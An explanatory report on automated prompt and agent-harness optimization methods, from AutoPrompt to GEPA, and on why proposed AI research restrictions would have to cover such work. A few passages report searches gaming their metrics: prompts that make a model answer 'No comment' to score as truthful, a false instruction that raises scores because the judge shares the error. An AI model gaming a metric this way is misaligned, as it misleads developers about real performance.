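# Automated optimization of prompts and agent designs, and the reach of AI research restrictions

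## What is being optimized, and what a research restriction is

Automated prompt and agent optimization uses search programs to improve the text and code around a language model without changing the model itself. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, and how well it does a job depends a good deal on what its users give it. People at first wrote that material by hand. Researchers now increasingly use programs to write it, and most of those programs use a language model.

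A research restriction is a rule that bans AI research or requires it to be monitored, either because the research would make AI more capable or because it would make a limit on computing power harder to verify. Most proposals for such rules come from people who want to slow or halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. This report covers automated optimization and research restrictions together because a program that finds a better way to run a model is doing AI research, even if the advance is sometimes very small.

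### A billing assistant, built three ways

Suppose a phone company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. The simplest version uses a single prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into an instruction and, optionally, worked examples. The company might write an instruction to answer politely from the attached bill, with amounts to the cent, and add two sample questions with good answers. Its software then adds the customer's question and latest bill, calls the model once and displays the reply. *HARBOR* (2026) describes this arrangement (one prompt, one call, one returned string) as the typical system of 2024.

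*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models react unpredictably to how a prompt explains the task, to the order of its parts and to its formatting. Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can therefore perform differently, so a search can find a better prompt even without changing what it asks for.

The single prompt works less well when customers ask about refunds and dead routers as well as charges. The developer might then build a pipeline, a program that calls the model several times in fixed steps, each with its own prompt. One call sorts the question by type, the next picks out the relevant lines of the bill, and the last writes the reply. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, calls this design a workflow and recommends it for tasks that split cleanly into fixed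 parts. The customer waits longer but gets a more accurate answer. The developer can also put ordinary checks between the steps, such as one that halts if the extracted lines do not add up to the total. However, the prompts now depend on each other. If the sorting step labels a refund request as a technical fault, rewording the last prompt will not fix the reply, and the developer cannot tell from a bad final answer alone which of the three prompts caused it.

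In an agent, the model picks the steps by running in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic singles out customer support as one of two promising uses, with tools that fetch order histories, issue refunds and update support tickets. For example, when a customer writes that she paid twice in March, a billing agent can look up her payments, find the duplicate, read the refund policy, send the money back and leave a note in a memory file for the next time she writes. No one specified that sequence in advance. Letting the model choose its steps costs money, and an early mistake can compound over later steps, so developers commonly add a stopping rule such as a maximum number of steps.

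Everything in the agent apart from the model is the harness: the prompts, the control flow, the tools, the memory and the code that decides what the model sees at each step. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) puts this as an equation, Agent = Model + Harness. *HGM-Dual* (2026) gives a more formal version, in which a harness is a triple

$$\mathcal{H} = (\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$$

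of prompt $\mathcal{P}$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and workflow $\mathcal{W}$. The edges of the term are loose. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* counts even the choice of model as part of the harness, which *HGM-Dual* rules out by holding the model constant. Older papers mostly say "scaffold" or "scaffolding" for the same thing.

A harness improvement makes an agent better without making its model more capable. For example, when Anthropic's engineers were building an agent to fix real software bugs, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They had spent more time on the agent's tools than on its main prompt.

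*A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) cites a growing body of work for the view that the harness often matters more to an agent's performance than the model does. How much a better harness helps depends a lot on the harness one starts with. In *Self-Harness*, where agents edit their own harnesses, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately start with a minimal one, which leaves more room for improvement than one that engineers have spent a year refining.

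### The weights stay fixed

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Inference means running the finished model to get an output, and it takes far less hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

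All three billing assistants could use the same model with the same weights. Rewriting a prompt or adding a refund tool does not change those weights, and testing whether the change helped takes only inference. The phone company could instead fine-tune the model by training it a little further on old support conversations, but this would change the weights and so count as training.

A large part of the appeal of prompt optimization is that, as Ramnath and colleagues point out, it needs no access to the weights of the model doing the task. A customer who rents a model over the internet can therefore do it, just as the company that built it can. The result is also ordinary text, which a person can read. Some methods are hybrids. A few train a small helper network only to edit prompts, and others tune a "soft prompt", a string of numbers in place of words, which usually requires access to the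 model's internals. Both kinds can leave the main model's weights unchanged.

### The search loop

A developer improving the billing prompt by hand tries it on some questions, sees what goes wrong, rewrites a sentence and tries again. An optimizer is a program that does this systematically. The methods differ in many details, but the two surveys, by Ramnath and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, describe them as having nearly the same basic structure.

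Say the phone company has 200 old billing questions with known correct answers. It sets 150 of them aside and gives the optimizer the other 50. It also needs a metric, a rule that turns a reply into a score; here, one point if the reply states the right amount. The model inside the assistant is the target model, the one whose prompt is up for improvement. The search then goes like this:

1. The optimizer runs the starting prompt on the 50 questions and records the score. One complete run of the assistant on one question is a rollout.
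2. A proposer, which is a language model with instructions to write better prompts, receives the current prompt and perhaps some of the failures. It writes ten new candidates. One of them might add that credits on the bill are negative amounts.
3. The optimizer scores every candidate on the same 50 questions, which takes 500 rollouts.
4. It keeps the best few, hands them back to the proposer, and repeats until the score stops rising or the money runs out.

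Ten rounds of this come to about 5,000 rollouts, all of them inference.

In symbols, the goal that Ramnath and colleagues set out is the prompt

$$\rho^{opt} = \arg\max_{\rho \in V} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{val}}\left[ f\left(M_{task}(\rho \oplus x)\right) \right]$$

where $\rho$ is a prompt from the set $V$ of all possible prompts, $x$ is a question from the sample $D_{val}$, $\rho \oplus x$ is the two joined together, $M_{task}$ is the target model and $f$ is the metric. In words: of all possible prompts, find the one with the highest average score. Nobody can do this exactly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{200}$ possible strings of 50 words, so the loop settles for a good prompt in the neighborhood of the ones it has tried. The formula for a whole agent in *HGM-Dual* has the same shape, with the harness $\mathcal{H}$ in place of the prompt.

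The proposer can be a stronger model than the target, or it can be the target model itself. Zhang and colleagues study the second arrangement. Their system groups an agent's failures by cause, then prompts the same model, running in its current harness, for several small and distinct edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure. Edits that pass a test go into the next version of the harness, and the cycle repeats with the same weights and scoring rule.

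The choice of metric matters a lot because the loop will favor anything that raises it. The search above would select a billing prompt that produces curt, slightly insulting replies if the amounts were correct. For tasks with a definite answer, the metric can be plain accuracy. For free-form writing, developers measure similarity to a reference answer or have another language model judge the reply, which requires an extra call each time and introduces that model's errors.

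### Why the optimizer must not see every question

The company set aside 150 questions because the winning score from a search is nearly always too high. Suppose 20 candidate prompts each have a true accuracy of 70 percent. On 50 questions, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If these chance variations are independent between prompts, the best of the 20 would score around 82 percent on average. The company would see a false gain of 12 points, which would grow as it tried more candidates.

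Candidates can also make real gains on the sample that don't help future customers. For example, a proposer that has read the failures may write into the prompt that the March surcharge was $4.20, which fixes three of the 50 questions.

A held-out test guards against both problems. The company scores the final prompt once, on questions that played no part in the search. Researchers vary in how strictly they follow this rule, even when they call a set "held-out". Zhang and colleagues divide their tasks into a held-in set and a held-out set, and the proposer is shown only the held-in failures. But they keep an edit only if it raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither. The held-out scores therefore help choose the winner, so some of the luck in the calculation above can still inflate them. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, one of their three models went from 40.5 to 61.9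 percent on the held-out set. Much of that gain is probably real, since the proposer could not tailor its edits to tasks it had not seen. Testing on a further set of tasks that played no role in accepting edits would give a more reliable figure.

### Why restrict research as well as compute

Most plans to limit AI development begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because large training runs need many expensive chips and a government can in principle count chips. But Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if governments control compute alone, progress continues through better data and algorithms. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, pairs its cap on training with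 limits on research. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a post in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that a better algorithm or dataset lets a smaller training run reach the same capability. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability fell tenfold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{24}$ in two years, and a cap of $10^{25}$ that rules it out now would then allow it.

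How fast the compute requirement falls is uncertain. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work. It averages the trends at different capability levels using subjective weights. Ho's personal best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho adds that much of the gain may come from better data, or from a few inventions that help mainly in very large training runs. In the latter case, a cap on compute would itself slow the progress that weakens it. The argument for restricting research does not depend on the high estimates. Even if the requirement only halved each year, a fixed cap would allow about a thousand times more capability-relevant computation after ten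 years. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would likely need some limits on research.

Those estimates are about training. A better harness gets more out of an existing model without changing the cost of training, so a cap on training compute would not limit it. Only the restriction on research in such a plan could, and the people drafting these restrictions have had human researchers in mind. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that inspectors might keep track of them and interview them about their work. Barnett expects restrictions focused on humans to be "far less effective" once AI systems can automate the research. No inspector would care about a phone company's billing prompt, but the same loop works just as well on an agent that writes software or runs machine-learning experiments,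 and it can run overnight unattended. This raises the question of what a rule against certain research forbids when a program finds the improvement instead of a person.

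## 2020 to 2023: models learn to write and select prompts

Early automatic searches needed access to the inside of a model. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built one, *AutoPrompt*, to find out what language models had already learned. Their models, BERT and RoBERTa, were tiny by today's standards (110 million and 355 million weights) and had learned to fill in blanks. To have such a model judge a film review, a researcher adds a few words and a blank after the review, then checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a word like "fantastic" or one like "terrible". The result depends heavily on the added words, and a bad choice makes the test underestimate what the model has learned.

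AutoPrompt picks the words with the gradient, the quantity that training uses to work out how a small change to each weight would change the model's error. AutoPrompt leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the prompt instead. It begins with a row of placeholder tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and replaces them one at a time. For each replacement it draws up a shortlist:

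$$\mathcal{V}_{cand} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\, w_{in}^{T}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{prompt}) \right]$$

Here $w_{in}$ is the list of numbers that represents token $w$ inside the model, $y$ is the right answer, and the gradient is taken at the position of the token to be replaced. The product estimates how much each token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ would raise the probability of the right answer. Because the estimate is only a linear approximation, the program then runs the model with each of the top $k$ tokens and keeps the best one.

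The best string the search found for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", inserted between the review and the blank. With it, the model classified 91.4 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 percent for a sensible prompt the researchers had written by hand. For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2 to 82.3 percent. Retraining RoBERTa for the task still did better, at 96.7 percent. *AutoPrompt* showed that a search could find more effective wording than a person, though people could learn little from the wording it found.

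*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reused the gradient search to write templates. The growing number of people who paid to use models over the internet could not use this search, because they received only text and no gradients.

### Guessing the instruction from examples

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write prompts. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), has this model, the proposer, infer an instruction from examples. If the task is to make nouns plural, APE gives the proposer five pairs such as "cat" and "cats" and requests the instruction that produced them. APE collects about 50 guesses, runs them on the target model and ranks them by accuracy. To save rollouts, it first scores every guess on a few training examples, then drops the weak ones and tests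 the rest on more.

APE optimized instructions for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks, with an average score of 0.810 against 0.749 (both averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results). An earlier method that took the model's guess without testing alternatives did worse than APE on all 24 tasks.

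Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the proposer rewords the best candidates and APE tests the new versions. The typical candidate improved, but the best one usually stayed the same, and quality leveled off after three rounds. They left this step out of the standard method. In another experiment, an early case of a search exploiting its metric, they selected instructions for truthful answers, and some of the winners made the model reply "No comment", which avoids false statements but is rarely useful.

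APE produced an alternative to "Let's think step by step", a well-known phrase for getting a model to write out its reasoning. APE's version begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way". Using it instead of the older phrase raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 40.7 to 43.0 percent. But when Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tried both phrases on Google's PaLM 2-L, the older one scored 71.8 percent and APE's scored 58.8 percent.

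### Criticism as a "textual gradient"

In APE's rewording step, the proposer gets a prompt and writes another with the same meaning, without any indication of how to improve it. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) used criticism in plain English to point toward a better prompt, as a substitute for the models' real gradients, which they could not see.

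The ProTeGi method first gives the proposer the current prompt and four examples that the target got wrong with it. The proposer returns four reasons why the prompt might have led to those mistakes, each called a "textual gradient". A second call gives the proposer the prompt, the mistakes and one of the reasons, and requests a rewritten prompt. A third call uses APE's paraphrasing instruction to produce two rewordings of each rewrite.

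ProTeGi keeps the four best prompts at every step, where a simpler search would keep one. This is a beam search, and it protects against betting everything on a prompt that turns out to be a dead end. Each of the four yields up to eight successors, and scoring all of those in full would be expensive. ProTeGi therefore treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a bandit problem. The next test questions go to the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

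$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the estimate of the prompt's score after $t$ steps, $N_t(p)$ is the number of questions it has had, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for a prompt with few trials, so one that was unlucky early on gets another chance. In a test on spotting jailbreaks (attempts to talk an AI system out of its rules), this way of choosing led to a score of 0.85. Spending the same budget evenly across the candidates led to 0.77.

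Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on detecting jailbreaks, hate speech, false statements and sarcasm in Arabic tweets, with GPT-3.5 as the model. It improved on the starting prompts by 15.3 percent on average. Much of that gain was easy to get, because engineers had written the starting prompts in one quick pass. Even undirected rewording in the style of APE came within 3.9 percent of ProTeGi. In a larger set of trials with a smaller scoring budget, criticism led to higher accuracy than rewording, by five percentage points on jailbreaks and one or two on the other tasks.

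Some of the proposer's criticisms were badly wrong. One of the jailbreak examples was a request for a list of child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The proposer criticized the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and its rewrite told the target to detect messages about grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi relies on the scoring step to discard such rewrites.

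Later papers built on the idea anyway. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) kept the beam search and added feedback from examples where the prompt produced correct answers. *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (2024) adapted the approach to grading students' short answers, using the correct grades to guide the model's reflection.

### A list of past prompts and their scores

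Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), by Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the criticism with a list of earlier prompts. The proposer sees the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, worst first, plus three sample problems with answers. The optimizer asks it for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. It makes this call eight times to get eight new prompts, scores them on a fixed sample of training problems, adds them to the list and keeps the best 20.

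To illustrate a round with the phone company's 50 billing questions, suppose the list holds only four prompts and the proposer writes four more. The prompts and scores are invented.

| Prompt | Origin | Correct out of 50 | Score | Stays on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the customer. | old | 27 | 54 | no |
| Answer the customer's question. | old | 29 | 58 | no |
| Read the bill, then answer. | old | 32 | 64 | yes |
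| Find the line the question is about, then answer. | old | 36 | 72 | yes |
| Answer quickly and with confidence. | new | 26 | 52 | no |
| Let's look at the bill together. | new | 30 | 60 | no |
| Quote the relevant line, then answer. | new | 37 | 74 | yes |
| Find every relevant line, add them up, then answer. | new | 41 | 82 | yes |

The proposer receives the four old prompts with their scores of 54, 58, 64 and 72. The scores rise as the prompts direct more attention to the bill, and language models are good at continuing a pattern, so two of the four new prompts direct even more attention to it. Testing the new prompts takes 200 rollouts. The best four of the eight make up the next list, which raises the average from 62 to 73 and leaves the proposer no weak prompts to imitate in the next round. Its input still doesn't include which questions the target got wrong, or the fact that adding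 up the lines was what helped. Part of the score of 82 may also be due to luck, which a later section discusses.

On GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L as the target, OPRO's best prompt was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2 percent on the test set, compared with 71.8 for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0 for no instruction. OPRO found it at step 107, but "Let's do the math!", found within the first six steps, already scored 76.3. The search tested prompts on a sample of about 260 problems, so six steps took roughly 12,500 rollouts and a full run of 200 steps took about 420,000. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 difficult tasks, OPRO's prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five percentage points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with a second Google model. Prompts often scored 5 to 20 points higher during the search than on the test questions.

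Repeated rounds helped OPRO much more than they had helped APE. When Yang and colleagues had the proposer write 50 prompts in one go, none beat the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8. OPRO probably gained more from repeated rounds because they could change a prompt's meaning, while APE's later rounds had to preserve it. The effects of wording were also hard to predict. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines that prompt with the standard phrase, scored 49.4.

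The scored list was also useful outside prompting. *In-Context Symbolic Regression* (2024) draws on it to search for mathematical functions that fit a dataset, scoring each function by its error.

### Evolving prompts, and the instructions that change them

Two other methods from September 2023 borrowed ideas from biological evolution. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) begins with a population of prompts, some written by people and some generated as in APE. The proposer receives two parent prompts and a fixed instruction to combine them and then alter the result, and it returns one child prompt. A prompt's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to its score, and only the best prompts survive each round. In a second version of EvoPrompt, the proposer finds where two prompts differ and changes only those parts, on the theory that whatever good prompts share is worth keeping.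 With a small open model, Alpaca-7b, this version averaged 77.1 percent over seven language tasks, against 73.8 for APE and 71.1 for prompts written by hand.

EvoPrompt gives no examples of the task to the model that proposes new prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it from two generic prompts on GSM8K, the prompts got worse. They were comparing EvoPrompt with their own method, so they had an interest in the result, but it suggests that EvoPrompt depends on good starting prompts.

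Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, also evolve the instructions given to the proposer. Each of the 50 members of their population consists of task prompts, usually two, and a mutation prompt, which may be as simple as "Make a variant of the prompt." Two operations carry the main idea:

$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P) \qquad\qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

In the first, the proposer receives a mutation prompt $M$ joined to a task prompt $P$ and returns a new task prompt. In the second, it receives a fixed instruction $H$ to summarize and improve what follows, joined to a mutation prompt, and returns a new mutation prompt. Promptbreeder has nine such operators and picks one at random each time. One of them gives the proposer a correct solution and has it generate an instruction that could have led to that solution, much as APE does.

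Promptbreeder draws two members of its population, scores both on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It runs for 20 to 30 generations. A mutation prompt survives when the task prompts attached to it win, and is not scored separately.

Promptbreeder reached 83.9 percent on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, ahead of OPRO's 80.2. The comparison slightly favors Promptbreeder, which applies two prompts in sequence and so calls the model twice per problem. Fernando and colleagues credit the result to the prompt "SOLUTION", which gives no guidance on arithmetic. On hate speech classification, a pair of long evolved prompts scored 89 percent, against 80 for a one-line prompt written by hand. Removing any of the self-referential operators hurt performance in nearly every case, and the most valuable operator was the one that reworded the task at the start.

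Fernando and colleagues also disagree with Yang and colleagues about scores. In their early trials, the model could not interpret the scores and copied prompts already on the list. They eventually sorted one list from worst to best but told the model that it ran from best to worst, because this made the new prompts more varied.

The researchers call the system self-improving, which is true in a narrow sense because the model improves the text that tells it how to improve text, without any change to its weights. However, $H$, the nine operators and the duels stay as the researchers wrote them. Later agents that can rewrite their own code also improve their own method of improvement, and they have far more they can change.

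### Do the models know what went wrong?

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested whether the proposer in methods like ProTeGi finds the cause of the errors it criticizes. They used GPT-4 as the proposer and two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat, as targets. They first gave every method the same starting prompts and search procedure. APE's undirected rewording then did about as well as the criticism methods on many tasks. It also generally beat OPRO, although the runs lasted ten steps, which is short for OPRO.

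Next, Ma and colleagues flipped the target's answers on the training questions, so that the proposer, GPT-4, had to explain mistakes the target had not made. If the criticisms depended on the real errors, the search should have done worse. It did about as well as before on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, object counting. The criticisms also hardly changed. In the counting task, GPT-4 repeatedly said that the target failed to count "a" or "an" as one, sometimes when the prompt already covered the point. From the second step on, more than half of all criticisms repeated something GPT-4 had already said about the same prompt's ancestors. Ma and colleagues suspect that the proposer makes educated guesses from its general knowledge of the task.

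The guesses still had some value. When Ma and colleagues used APE to reword prompts that had already been through one or two rounds of criticism, the best results beat those from rewording the original prompts on most tasks. Criticism had added something useful to the prompts, but it took more sampling to find a wording that the target model would follow. Part of the problem was that the target models often didn't follow instructions. When asked to include the word "Alright" in its reply, or to repeat the question first, Llama did so less than half the time in most steps, and GPT-3.5 usually less than 30 percent of the time. Llama improved much more when GPT-4 wrote out a procedure with a worked demonstration and then broke down whichever step had failed. On the counting task, this raised Llama's accuracy from 48.5 to 88.5 percent in two rounds, compared with 45.5 percent for the best criticism-based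 prompt.

A second doubt concerned models that optimize their own prompts. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, ran OPRO on GSM8K with the same model as proposer and target. This is the accuracy they found, in percent:

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
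| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

They conclude that small models lack the ability to optimize themselves. The strongest model did gain, but the other results fit that conclusion less well. The smallest LLaMA gained as much as Gemini Pro, and its winning prompt was "The correlation is present", a strange way to begin the answer to a math problem. The largest LLaMA ended up with the same phrase and lost 11 points. A developer could avoid such losses by including the standard phrase among the starting prompts. The method's continued dependence on people is a more lasting worry. With LLaMA-2-13B, four hand-written versions of the instructions to the proposer led to final scores between 10.4 and 31.2 percent, so some of the work of prompt writing had shifted to writing those instructions.

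All of these models are long out of date, and a stronger proposer might diagnose errors better. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators. Giving the search false answer keys did not significantly lower scores on any of the three. Leaving the answers out did lower scores on the logic puzzles in the simplest version of the search. The main comparisons used 30 runs per setting, enough to detect a large effect about 80% of the time, so they could have missed a small one. The researchers think the search mostly finds general advice, such as to reason in steps or to keep answers within the length limit, and seldom learns anything from a particular question.

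One of their best prompts told the model, wrongly, that the logic puzzles always have a definite answer. The right reply to a few is "unknown", but the model gave that reply far too often, so the false instruction raised its score. The prompt came from a run in which a second model judged the answers, and that judge had made the same mistake.

Melcer and colleagues also found that accuracy on the training questions stopped rising after the first ten steps, whereas OPRO's accuracy had risen for a hundred steps or more. They suggest that newer models write a fairly complete prompt on the first try, which leaves less for later rounds to add. Their result is for single prompts. Optimizers for whole pipelines, where the hard part is finding which prompt caused a failure, still use written criticism. One of them, GEPA, combines it with evolutionary selection.

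## 2023 to 2026: optimizing whole pipelines

The methods so far improve a single prompt and score the model's output. A pipeline has several prompts, but usually only its final output is scored, and that score does not show which steps helped or hurt. The phone company knows the right final amount for each of its old billing questions, but it has no record of the correct outputs for the earlier steps, which sort the question and pick out the relevant lines of the bill. It would have to label those outputs by hand for every question.

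Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit assignment problem. In their early experiments, changing one prompt at a time and checking the final score worked no better than other approaches and took much longer. One difficulty is that a better prompt may not raise the score until another step improves too.

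### Declaring the steps and compiling the prompts

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a free programming framework in which developers mostly stop writing prompts. For each step, the developer declares the inputs and outputs in a line such as "bill, question -> relevant_lines". DSPy infers from these names what the step should do and builds a prompt from them. The developer also picks a general technique for the step, such as having the model reason before it answers, and connects the steps with ordinary Python code.

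An optimizer then compiles the program. It takes the program, some training questions and a metric, and returns the same program with better prompts. If the company later switches to another model or adds a step, it can recompile the program instead of reworking long prompts by hand.

DSPy's first optimizers mainly looked for worked examples, using a procedure called bootstrapping. The optimizer runs the unimproved pipeline on the training questions and records each step's input and output. It keeps this record, or trace, only if the final answer passes the metric. Each step in a successful trace supplies a worked example for that step's prompt. When the billing assistant correctly answers a question about a March bill, the optimizer gains an example of a well-sorted question and one of well-chosen bill lines, although nobody labeled either. The optimizer then tries random selections of these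 examples and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Bootstrapping assumes that every step in a successful run was right, so it doesn't have to work out which step caused a failure. This assumption is sometimes false, since a pipeline can reach the right amount by luck, but bootstrapping keeps only the examples that raise the score.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-3.5 did about as well with bootstrapped examples (72.9 percent) as with examples whose reasoning was written by people (72.4 percent). On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles, a pipeline that writes two search queries and then answers scored 31.2 percent with randomly chosen examples and 39.6 percent with bootstrapped ones. Compiling took minutes or tens of minutes.

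In one of the largest gains, a single-step program with no designated place for reasoning went from 25.2 to 61.7 percent on GSM8K. The bootstrapped examples had shown the model that it could reason inside the answer field, and such answers could still be marked correct because the metric checked only the last number.

### A statistical model of the scores

MIPRO, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, searches over instructions and examples together. It bootstraps several sets of examples for each step, as DSPy does. A proposer then writes several instructions for each step from summaries of the data and the program's code. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each of the billing assistant's three steps would give a million combinations, far too many to test.

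MIPRO therefore tries a combination on a small random batch of questions and uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Its statistical model, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides the combinations already tried into a better group and a worse group. It then favors a new combination $c$ with a high value of

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}$$

where $\ell(c)$ estimates how likely the combination would be in the better group and $g(c)$ how likely it would be in the worse one. If most of the good combinations share one instruction for the line-picking step and few of the bad ones contain it, that instruction gets more trials. The credit comes entirely from these statistics, and MIPRO never examines what went wrong inside a run. From time to time it tests the leading combination on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best one that has passed through this fuller test.

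This search can only choose among the instructions written at the start. If none of the ten instructions for a step mentions credits on the bill, the search can't produce one that does.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and it beat the other optimizers on five. Examples usually mattered more than instructions. In HoVer, a pipeline searches Wikipedia for the articles needed to check a claim. The unoptimized pipeline found 25.3 percent of those articles. Better instructions raised this to about 33 percent, better examples to between 37 and 38 percent, and both together to 39.0 percent. Instructions mattered more on a version of HotpotQA with special formatting rules for people, dates and places, because a handful of examples cannot show all the rules. The score on that task rose from 6 percent to 10.4 percent with examples, 14.6 percent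 with instructions and 23.3 percent with both.

### Passing criticism backward

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended ProTeGi's written criticism to pipelines with several steps. The method is modeled on backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working back from the final error through the layers to find how each one contributed. TextGrad works back through a pipeline in a similar way, but passes sentences instead of numbers.

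In the billing assistant, an evaluating call might first object that the total leaves out a $5 credit. A second call receives this objection, along with the input and output of the reply-writing step, and explains how the input could have been better: the extracted lines should have included the credit. A third call takes that explanation back to the line-picking step and concludes that its prompt should mention credits. A last call rewrites the prompt accordingly. The general rule is

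$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \text{successors}(v)} \nabla\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

where $v$ is any piece of text in the pipeline, $w$ is a text that a later step produced from it, and $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$ is the criticism of $w$. The operator $\nabla$ is a model call that turns criticism of the output into criticism of the input. The union means that a text used in several places collects criticism from all of them. A pass through the pipeline adds at most one call per connection between texts.

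TextGrad's calculus notation is only an analogy. The paper's prompt experiments tuned a single prompt, so they did not test the backward pass across steps. Using feedback from GPT-4o, TextGrad raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on an object-counting task from 77.8 to 91.9 percent, while DSPy's bootstrapped examples reached 84.9 percent. Both methods reached 81.1 percent on GSM8K.

### GEPA: reflection on traces

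*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, combined written criticism with an evolutionary search. The group, which includes several of the researchers behind DSPy and MIPRO, presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

A candidate in GEPA is a full set of prompts for the pipeline, and the pool starts with just the original set. GEPA divides the available questions into feedback questions, which the proposer may learn from, and selection questions, which serve only to compare candidates. It then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

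1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of its prompts to revise, taking the pipeline's steps in turn.
3. Run the parent on three feedback questions. Record the trace of every step, the score, and any comments from the evaluator.
4. Give the current prompt and these records to the proposer, which reflects on what went well or badly and writes a new version. This is the mutation.
5. Run the new candidate on the same three questions. If its score is higher than the parent's, run it on all the selection questions and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.

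GEPA revises each step's prompt in turn, so it never has to identify which prompt caused a failure. The proposer uses the whole trace to find how the current prompt could be improved. If that prompt didn't cause the failure, the rewrite usually won't improve the score, and GEPA discards it.

The evaluator's comments give the proposer much more information than a score does. For a programming task they can include the compiler's error messages, and for HotpotQA they list the documents that the pipeline has not yet found. In one HotpotQA run, the prompt for the second search was initially "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned it into a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

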